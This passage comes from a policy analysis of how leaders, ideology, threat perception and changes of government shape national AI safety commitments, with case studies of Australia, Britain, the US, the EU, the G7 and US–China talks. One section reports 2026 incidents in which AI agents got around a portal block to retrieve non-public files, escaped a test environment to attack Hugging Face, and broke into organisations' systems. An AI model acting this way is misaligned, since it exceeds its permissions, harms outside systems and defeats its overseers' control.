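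Those figures could be misleading if personalist regimes spent more years on their programmes because they were slow to finish them, so Way and Weeks also analysed programme starts alone. In their basic model, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as another regime to start a programme in a given year. This estimate is less certain because the lists contain only 15 and 17 starts.

They offer two reasons for the pattern. The first is that a personalist dictator fears that a strong army might stage a coup, whereas a nuclear programme deters foreign enemies while leaving the weapon with scientists. The second is that few people at home can stop the programme, even when it is expensive and brings sanctions.

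The second reason transfers more easily to AI. A dictator without veto players can push ahead quickly with a dangerous system, but can also agree to limits without persuading a legislature, and drop them just as easily. Regime type would then affect how quickly policy changes more than which policy the leader prefers. Way and Weeks note that people with extreme personalities often build such regimes, so the effect of regime type is also hard to separate from that of the leader's character.

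Way and Weeks do not classify Xi's government because their data end in 2009, three years before he took power. Since then, Xi has concentrated power and, in 2018, removed the limit on presidential terms. But Way and Weeks describe China's large, relatively professional bureaucracy as a possible veto player on some important decisions. A leader with Xi's authority still needs ministries to write and enforce detailed rules.

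China's rules on generative AI show that officials revise their plans. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a strict draft and invited comments. The draft made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and gave them three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. Chinese companies and legal scholars argued that parts of it were unworkable. That July, the regulator and six other agencies issued a final version that dropped the deadline and asked companies to take effective steps to improve data quality. It also exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public.

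Companies got much of what they wanted, but so did the agencies responsible for economic growth and technology, which had their own reasons to soften the draft. Outsiders cannot see how the agencies bargained, so they cannot tell how much of the change was due to lobbying. The rules mostly concerned what chatbots may say to the public, which top leaders can leave to regulators, but Xi dealt with the use of AI in war himself, at his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen.

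## The view that threat perception and ideology decide

Voters, companies and ministries press for policies they think will protect them, so their demands depend on what they fear. This explanation starts with what leaders see as threats. Their ideology, meaning their lasting beliefs about markets, the state and sovereignty, then influences which remedies they will accept.

### Three different fears

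Studies that treat AI as a single "threat" often merge three beliefs that lead to different policies.

A leader may believe that AI itself is dangerous, because a system could escape control or help a criminal. Such a leader has reason to support testing, incident reporting and a power to stop releases, even if other countries do nothing. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, expressed this belief in October 2026 when he told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

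A leader may instead believe that a rival with AI is dangerous. This belief favours faster development and limits on chip exports, and it makes safety rules at home seem to help the rival. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* describes the Trump administration's view that slowing down would give China the lead.

A leader may instead believe that regulation is dangerous because it drives away investment or gives foreign officials control over domestic companies. A leader who believes this tends to favour existing law and voluntary pledges. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. In the same remarks, he called AI "almost completely good" but added, "we have to watch it".

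Most leaders hold more than one of these beliefs, and the combination affects which commitments they favor. A leader who fears both AI and a rival country has a reason to seek limits that bind both countries, while one who fears AI a little and regulation a lot will prefer company pledges like the one Trump brokered in September. In the earlier example of two states, the accident risk at which racing stops being worthwhile reflects only the fear of AI itself.

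Australia's cybersecurity agency named two of the dangers in its annual threat report on 27 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports the agency's warning that AI was helping state-backed hackers and that the unintended actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had created new threats. These dangers call for different policies, since export controls on chips would do nothing about an American company's stray agent and hackers in China or Russia would be unaffected by a reporting duty for that company.

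### What ideology adds

An alarming incident can change threat perception within days, while ideology changes slowly. Two leaders who are equally afraid of AI could therefore choose different remedies. One might prefer a state regulator, while the other might prefer auditors hired by the companies.

Attitudes to markets are one source of difference. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech given on 15 July 2026, the Australian prime minister, Albanese (2026), contrasted Thatcherism and Reaganomics with Australia's decision in the same years to create Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. He promised mandatory national standards for AI, but he also wanted to attract frontier AI companies and said his government would not try to legislate for every possible risk. His ideology led him to set terms for the market while still welcoming the companies.

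Belief in national sovereignty can support opposite policies. Trump invokes it against international rules. Albanese invoked it to argue for regulation, warning against handing control of Australia's security to "foreign monopolies". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, wants Europe to build its own models so that it does not depend on American or Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A leader's belief in sovereignty is little help in predicting policy unless we also know whether the powerful companies are domestic or foreign.

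A government can regulate AI strictly at home and still refuse to let other states influence its rules. Albanese's government accepts both domestic and international rules. On 21 September 2026 it joined more than 20 countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models.

### The language of AI security in the EU, US and China

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to map such differences through the vocabulary of official texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a 15-term window along each text, one term at a time, and recorded which terms appeared in it together.

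Their score for a pair of terms, normalised pointwise mutual information, is log[*P*(*x*,*y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))] divided by −log *P*(*x*,*y*). Here *P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and *P*(*x*,*y*) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. In the EU texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975. The published scores imply about 7,450 windows, so the two words would appear together in about 213 by chance. They appear together in 715, which gives a score of 0.52.

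Guo and Zhang also built a network of terms for each government. They measured how many links each term had and to what extent it was linked to other well-connected terms, which they took as a sign of where power is exercised in practice.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms best linked to other well-connected terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
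| Term closest to "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |
| Mentions of "safety" | 154 | 26 | 196 |

They concluded that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States treats it as a system that engineers should make reliable, and China treats it as infrastructure that could disturb social order. If so, all three could sign a declaration on "AI safety" without agreeing on what the danger is.

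The European result has the most data behind it. The finding that Americans think of safety as an engineering property seems to depend on a single mention each of "robustness" and "reliability", the two closest terms. Each appears in exactly 15 windows, and a word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows. Some of the apparent merging of technical safety with national security in the Chinese result comes from the language rather than policy, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

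A document's type also affects what it mentions. The AI Act regulates products, so it would mention certifiers whatever its drafters feared. Guo and Zhang produced one network per government for the whole period, so they cannot show whether Biden and Trump saw the danger differently.

### Nearby and structural harms in African policy

Many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan (2026) quote him at the start of *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, their study of African policy. They gathered 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union. The collection was too small and mixed for statistical methods, so they read and rated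 every document by hand.

They distinguished "proximate" harms, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, from "structural" ones. The structural harms include power concentrated in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals in conflict with human welfare.

All 14 strategies strongly emphasize economic development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in Morocco's and Nigeria's strategies, medium or medium-high in six others, and low in those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia. When the strategies discussed safety, they mostly dealt with nearby harms, and none paid much attention to structural harms.

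Iluobe and Selvan give several reasons. Governments short of money for hospitals and electricity may put off dangers that seem distant. Disinformation also has identifiable victims, including politicians themselves, and officials can respond to it with familiar laws. No African government can break up a concentration of AI power in California by passing a law at home.

The last reason makes silence hard to interpret. A minister who never mentions loss of control over AI may think it unlikely, may think it likely but beyond the government's power, or may never have considered it. The ratings also depend on the speaker and the audience. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its speeches scored low. Nigeria's strategy scored high and its speeches medium. Foreign donors and specialists may read a strategy closely, while officials speaking at an investment conference have to attract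 investors.

Texts are good evidence of what a government wants others to see as its priorities, but weaker evidence of what its leaders believe, how strongly they believe it, or whether officials enforce the policy. Comparing texts over time is more informative, especially when the same leader speaks before and after an event few people expected.

### The incidents of 2026

Several such events happened in the summer of 2026. In June an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics blocked an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending. The agent got around the block and retrieved non-public files. In mid-July agents running on two OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

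The direct harm in Australia was small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the incidents showed officials that an agent could break into outside systems without anyone telling it to. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August and notified Australia on 10 September, and Albanese made it public on 24 September.

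| Government | Earlier position | Main responses in 2026 | Form of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Shelved mandatory guardrails in December 2025, promised mandatory standards in July 2026 | Review ordered in September; all 18 recommendations accepted on 10 November | Promise of a law and a regulator |
| UK | No AI law, but a public institute that tests models | Minister open to regulation on 4 August; cyber-defence plans on 12 October | Possible changes to a cybersecurity bill |
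| US | Biden's reporting order revoked in January 2025 | White House talks with companies on 4 August; accord on 29 September | Voluntary pledge |
| EU | AI Act passed in 2024 | First formal requests for information on 29 August; more questions on 6 November | Enforcement of existing law |

Australia's policy changed the most. In December 2025 the government paused work on ten mandatory guardrails (Johnson 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*) and set up an AI Safety Institute instead. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes the institute as an advisory body without statutory powers. In his July speech, before any of the incidents were public, Albanese returned to mandatory rules, but the details concerned copyright and data centres' location, electricity and water.

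By 10 November he was promising much more. The planned law would create a regulator to evaluate models and impose penalties, and would require companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government would also consider changes to criminal law. The review was more cautious than the prime minister. Its third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting.

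In Britain, the minister's alarm was greater than the change in policy. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that on 12 October Narayan cited the Australian breach and called one in Britain "likely, if not inevitable". He announced that the government would make more use of AI to find weaknesses in its systems and might amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the amendments would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

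The United States kept to voluntary measures. Several companies met White House officials on 4 August to discuss safeguards, and the accord followed on 29 September. Virkkunen told a panel of scientists in October that agents had attacked American websites as well as European and Australian ones, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Trump nevertheless repeated his opposition to regulation in November.

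The EU already had a law, under which its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information 27 days later, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Legislators had chosen the August date long before the incidents, so the incidents can explain only how the Commission used its powers. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

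The incidents also pushed the Commission towards a broad reading of the AI Act. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, although some lawyers think it does not cover models that companies are still testing.

### Exposure or prior ideology

Each government mostly used the kind of measure it already preferred. The EU enforced its law, the United States turned to company pledges, and Britain relied on testing and cyber defence. Australia planned legislation, the approach it had used to ban under-16s from social media. If exposure to harm had decided policy, the United States would have reacted at least as strongly as Australia, because agents had entered systems in both countries and the companies responsible were American. Britain, which had reported no comparable breach, would have reacted least.

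Exposure does help explain what Australia added between July and November. Albanese and his party governed throughout, so a change of leader or ideology cannot account for it. But Australia was already moving towards stricter rules, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) notes that ministers had been hardening their rhetoric before the breach. Some tightening would probably have happened without the breach, but little in the July speech suggested a safety regulator or new criminal offences.

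Left-right ideology does not explain the difference between Australia and Britain, since Labour parties govern both. Party family did, however, strongly divide speakers in the parliamentary speeches on AI and work. National interest is a more serious rival explanation. Australia and the EU are home to few frontier developers, so they have less to lose from rules for these companies than the United States does, as the structural view would predict. Australia had even less to lose from a duty to report breaches by AI companies' agents, because OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October that they would welcome one.

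On 9 October Virkkunen predicted that countries unwilling to regulate AI would soon change their minds, because serious incidents were likely without guardrails. The American response so far does not support her prediction, but the incidents have done little harm. A government might ignore a stolen file but react very differently if an incident forced a hospital to close.

### Whether leaders mean what they say

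The main objection to explanations based on belief is that leaders may choose a policy first and then state whatever belief suits it. For example, a president could talk about China when the aim is to please investors, or a prime minister could talk about rogue machines to look strong. Australia's response to the OpenAI data breach gives some grounds for this suspicion. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that assistant minister Andrew Charlton said the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities. The government also used the breach to strengthen its case for joining the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

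Defenders of the explanation reply that researchers can check public statements against private records, earlier statements and actions that required some sacrifice. Some private records from Australia are already available, because on 23 November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in response to a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nine days passed between OpenAI's first email and when the prime minister's office learned of the breach. The delay is weak evidence of what the prime minister believed, since he could not have been alarmed by a breach he had not heard about. The messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. This concern about publicity is compatible with a real fear of AI but does not establish one.

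Early statements are useful because a leader cannot tailor them to an event that has not happened. Albanese's July speech shows that he favoured mandatory rules before he could cite the breach to support them. Trump's dislike of AI regulation also predates the incidents, since he had already revoked Biden's order. But his consistency alone does not show whether he dislikes regulation for its own sake or fears that it would help China.

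An act that involves some sacrifice can sometimes show which of these motives a leader has. In September 2026 Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their latest models until American laboratories had tested them, though Britain had regained access by October. British testing was voluntary, so a president who feared only regulation had little reason to interfere. The request suggests that he cared about national control over the models, even against an ally.

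An Australian AI law would cause friction with Washington, which already objects to Australia's social media rules. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told TimesLIVE that the government either did not expect an American backlash or had decided that local concern about AI risks favoured action. If he is right about local concern, even a law that strains relations with Washington might be better evidence of what voters fear than of what Albanese fears. The government does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027, and it has already proposed mandatory guardrails once and shelved them.

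## What happens to commitments when the leader changes

If individual leaders determine a country's AI safety commitments, those commitments should change when a new leader takes office and stay much the same until the next change of leader. The United States, Britain, Canada and South Korea have all changed leaders since the Bletchley summit, and Britain has done so twice.

| Country | Change of leader | New governing party? | Before | After |
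|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sunak to Starmer, July 2024 | Yes | Hosted Bletchley, no AI law | Promised a law but introduced none, refused in Paris |
| US | Biden to Trump, January 2025 | Yes | Order on safety tests | Order revoked, refused in Paris |
| Canada | Trudeau to Carney, March 2025 | No | AI bill, which lapsed in January 2025 | Bill not revived |
| South Korea | Yoon to Lee, June 2025 | Yes | AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 | Act took effect in January 2026 |
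| Britain | Starmer to Burnham, July 2026 | No | No AI law | Little change until November 2026 |

If the leader matters most, policy should change at all five handovers. If the party matters most, policy should change only at the three that brought a new party to power. On the structural view, a handover should make no difference unless the country's position changed at the same time. A common cause, such as a new technology that many governments want, could also explain the changes. Governments should then move in the same direction at about the same time, whether or not they have a new leader.

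### The United States after Biden

Biden's order on safety tests lasted just under 15 months, until Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The American lead in AI and the rivalry with China were the same that day as the day before. A structural or common-cause explanation might show why any president would eventually have weakened the order, but neither can explain why Trump revoked it when he did. Biden had also kept the order while competing with China. His administration expanded export controls on chips to hold back Chinese AI, as Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

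The timing therefore suggests that the new president or his party was responsible, but the American case alone cannot show which, because both changed on the same day. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, but this is weak evidence for the party's role because Trump was already its candidate and had a large say in the platform. Kraus finds that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused a non-profit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Another Republican president who shared this view might also have revoked the order.

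However, not all Republicans oppose AI rules. Republican-controlled Texas and Utah passed AI laws in 2025. Trump's own record is also mixed. In 2020, during his first term, the United States joined the other G7 countries and several more in founding the Global Partnership on AI, whose members promised to support responsible development. Trump would not have allowed that if he had a fixed personal dislike of international AI commitments, though the partnership required little of its members and AI was a smaller industry then. A clean test would need one Republican president to succeed another while the country's situation stayed much the same.

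Trump's policy also changed while he was in office. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying a possible order to ensure that such models were proven safe before release. The order Trump issued in June was voluntary, so companies could choose whether to give the government early access to their models. The federal testing centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic.

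Neither the president nor the party had changed, so the new model is the most likely reason for the shift. But Biden had ordered companies to report their tests, while Trump only invited them to cooperate. The leader or party may therefore have less effect on whether a government reacts to an alarming model than on how much it is willing to require of companies.

### Votes at the United Nations

Votes in the UN General Assembly make comparison easier, because nearly every government responds to the same text on the same day. In 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to. The resolution mainly asked for governments' views and a report. According to the United Nations, 164 states voted in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. The United States neither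 opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that the committee passed a follow-up in November 2024, while Biden was still president, by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions.

On 1 December 2025, under Trump, the United States voted against the next resolution, which passed with 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The other five opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. But the 2025 text asked for more than the 2023 one. It called on governments to finish the elements of an agreement on these weapons, with a view to negotiating one later. Even a president who accepted a report might have objected to that.

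A second resolution, on military AI in general, allows a closer comparison. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a text in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025. The 2025 text provided for a three-day meeting to exchange views, which would have required very little of the United States. American diplomats objected that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. That objection matches what Trump has said about globalist regulation, and the reversal took only a year, so a change of leader or party fits the evidence better than a change in American power.

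Elsewhere, a new leader did not usually lead a country to oppose or abstain. Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea all changed leaders between the 2023 and 2025 votes on autonomous weapons, but none of them opposed or abstained in either year. Some governments changed their votes without changing leaders. Israel, under Benjamin Netanyahu, abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2025. India, under Narendra Modi, voted against in 2023 but neither opposed nor abstained in 2025. China, under Xi Jinping, abstained both times.

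The United States changed its policy on binding limits much less than its votes on these resolutions. States discuss an autonomous weapons treaty in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one country can block a decision. In December 2024, with Biden in office, Human Rights Watch named the United States, India, Israel and Russia as military powers that had exploited this rule. Two years later, governments in Geneva agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments. The structural view would predict that a leading military power would hold a similar position under two such different presidents.

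National position also seems to explain a third vote from December 2025. The Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, and nine states voted against the resolution. Six of them have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel (which has never confirmed it), North Korea, Russia and the United States. The leaders of these six had little in common politically. But this was the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, so there is no earlier vote to show whether Biden would have supported it.

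### Britain under three prime ministers

Sunak made AI safety a personal project when he hosted the Bletchley summit, but he did not pass a law to regulate frontier AI. Labour seemed likely to go further. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary under Keir Starmer, had said Labour would replace the voluntary codes with a law requiring frontier developers to release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*.

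The retreat began within two weeks of Starmer taking office. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the government had been expected to include an AI bill in the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, but removed it at the last minute without giving a reason. Trump had not yet won his election, so his policies could not have been the cause. They may have influenced the later refusal in Paris, three weeks after Trump took office.

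Instead of keeping Labour's promise, Starmer continued Sunak's practice of testing models without regulating their developers. He also kept Sunak's AI Safety Institute, though after the Paris summit the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not study bias or freedom of speech. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes a capacity that Conservative and Labour governments built up over three years. A simple leader or party explanation does not account for this continuity. It does fit the structural explanation that a country with few frontier developers wants to stay attractive to foreign ones, and it also fits the pressure on any governing party to deliver growth.

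Britain's next handover better separates the leader's influence from the party's, because Andy Burnham and Starmer, whom he replaced on 20 July 2026, both belong to Labour. If the new leader's own beliefs had decided policy, it should have changed soon afterwards, but in September Mondaq found no progress towards a government AI bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but it lacked the government's support. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office.

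Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence because the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a technology lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains on unlicensed material, but that is not a ban on building the model.

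Burnham's position changed in November, four months after the handover. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers. He had also received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI companies had come much closer to systems that improve themselves without human involvement. The Straits Times reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

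On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for an international "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is used for good. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier models and improving cyber defences.

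The timing fits a change in perceived threat better than a change of leader, since the same prime minister had given AI little attention four months earlier. Another prime minister might have responded to the letter differently, but there is no way to observe that. The new measures leave much of the old policy in place. Burnham promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, and to review whether it should also cover government services. He did not announce a law requiring frontier developers to test their models.

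### Canada's bill and South Korea's law

Canada also changed leaders while the same party stayed in office. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. The bill would have placed duties on companies that build or run "high-impact" AI systems. It was still in committee in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, which cancelled every unfinished government bill.

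Mark Carney became prime minister in March and did not revive Trudeau's AI bill. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. The party in power stayed the same, so the shift could reflect the change of leader, but Carney's circumstances may also explain it. Trudeau had failed to pass the bill in two and a half years without a majority in Parliament, so Carney inherited a lapsed bill rather than a working policy. He also had a reason to avoid a dispute over American technology companies, since Trump was imposing tariffs on Canada and talking about annexing it.

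Other Canadian commitments continued. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which the Trudeau government had set up, agreed in 2025 to work with its British counterpart. Under Carney, Canada also endorsed the A Coruña text on military AI, although the United States did not. The party explanation fits these commitments better than the leader explanation. Other governments were also emphasizing AI adoption at the time, so a common cause could plausibly explain Carney's emphasis on it.

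South Korea's AI Basic Act survived the change to a president from the other main party. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The act requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of systems used in areas such as health care, and take safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It also promotes the AI industry, and Kraus cites commentators who thought it much friendlier to innovation than the EU's AI Act.

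Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed Yoon's removal and took office in June 2025. The act came into force seven months later. This is only weak evidence against the idea that policy changes with the leader or the party in power, because Lee's Democratic Party already held a majority in the Assembly when the act passed with almost unanimous support. Lee had no reason to repeal a law that his own party had voted for. A law that the incoming president's party had opposed would be a stronger test.

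### Why a law can outlast its author

An American executive order directs federal agencies to use powers that the president already has. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require the reporting of safety tests, so he could impose this duty, and Trump could end it, without a vote in Congress. Both houses of Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024. If they had written the duty into law, Trump could have told officials to enforce it less strictly, but he would have needed Congress to repeal it.

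Repealing a law is hard even for a president whose party controls the legislature, because members have to spend time on it and defend their votes. Companies that have already paid to comply may also prefer to keep the law. An executive order is most vulnerable to revocation on a new president's first day, when revoking it is easy and pleases supporters. Bills that have not yet passed are even less secure. The Canadian bill lapsed without being voted down, and the British one was never introduced in Parliament.

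The comparison between the Korean law and the American order still exaggerates the effect of legal form. Legislatures usually pass laws that have broad support, and broad support would also protect an order. Biden may have used an order because he could not get a law through Congress. If so, part of the difference in survival is a selection effect.

A new government can also leave a law in place and change how it works. Lee's government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines under the AI Basic Act. Another president might have done the same out of ordinary caution with a new law, but because of the delay, the law's survival is stronger evidence of adoption than of implementation.

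A public body can survive a change of leader without a law of its own, but the new leader can give it different work. The Trump administration kept Biden's AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and asked it to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. It has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Comparing the number of institutes before and after January 2025 would miss the large change in this one's instructions.

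### The G7's move from safety to adoption

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of seven wealthy democracies started the Hiroshima AI Process. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which included testing for biological threats and other risks and investing in cybersecurity. The G7's 2024 texts covered both risks and opportunities. At the 2025 summit in Canada, leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found no use of the word "safety" in the statement, which dealt mainly with growth, energy supply and helping small firms adopt AI.

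| Country | Leader at the 2023 summit | Leader at the 2025 summit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Trudeau | Carney | Leader only |
| France | Macron | Macron | None |
| Germany | Scholz | Merz | Leader and party |
| Italy | Meloni | Meloni | None |
| Japan | Kishida | Ishiba | Leader only |
| UK | Sunak | Starmer | Leader and party |
| US | Biden | Trump | Leader and party |

The new parties in power do not share an ideology. Britain moved left, while Germany and the United States moved right. Two leaders accepted both the 2023 and the 2025 texts. Five separate changes of leader would be unlikely to produce the same new emphasis by coincidence, so a common cause is an appealing explanation.

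But all seven governments have to agree on a joint statement, so any one of them can keep a word out. Trump alone might explain why "safety" is missing, especially as the other leaders wanted to avoid a quarrel with him over trade and Ukraine. The statement is therefore one piece of evidence about the group, not seven separate decisions. What the members did on their own is better evidence, particularly before Trump returned to office.

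France is the clearest case of a government changing its position under the same leader, Emmanuel Macron. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's draft AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and argued for voluntary self-regulation. Biden was still US president. Between the two positions, ChatGPT was released and investors put €105 million into Mistral, a new French AI company. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister from Macron's party, warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

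Something similar happened in Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a major AI law in 2024 and a year later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In both places the leader stayed the same while the commercial value of AI became much clearer. Kraus also points to industry lobbying, the use of AI in the war in Ukraine, and the fear of falling further behind the United States and China. That fear is a structural cause, but it affected many countries at once.

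Kraus nevertheless considers Trump's return a major reason for the shift, and the dates give some support to both explanations. The move towards adoption began before Trump took office, so he cannot have started it, but the G7 still discussed risks at length in 2024 and almost stopped in 2025. Comparing countries that changed leaders with countries that did not can help separate the effect of a new leader from the shared trend, but the comparison fails if Trump influenced both groups.

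New models and incidents in 2026 made AI risk a concern again in Washington and London, but Trump and Burnham drew different conclusions. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States, to sign his compact in Manchester in November 2027, when Trump will still be president if he serves his full term.

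## What the United States and China agreed under two presidents

If rivalry determines what governments promise about AI, its effect should be clearest between the United States and China, which lead in the technology, have nuclear weapons and distrust each other. Their talks also allow a comparison of American presidents, because Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed about AI regulation but both negotiated with the same Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

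| Meeting | US president | Understanding on AI | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries from both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry and Bessent |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump | A dialogue and a separate channel for incidents | Written statements from both governments |
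| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Bessent's television interview |

### Geneva and Lima under Biden

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, whereas the United States treated them as a specialised way to manage risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this diplomacy modest.

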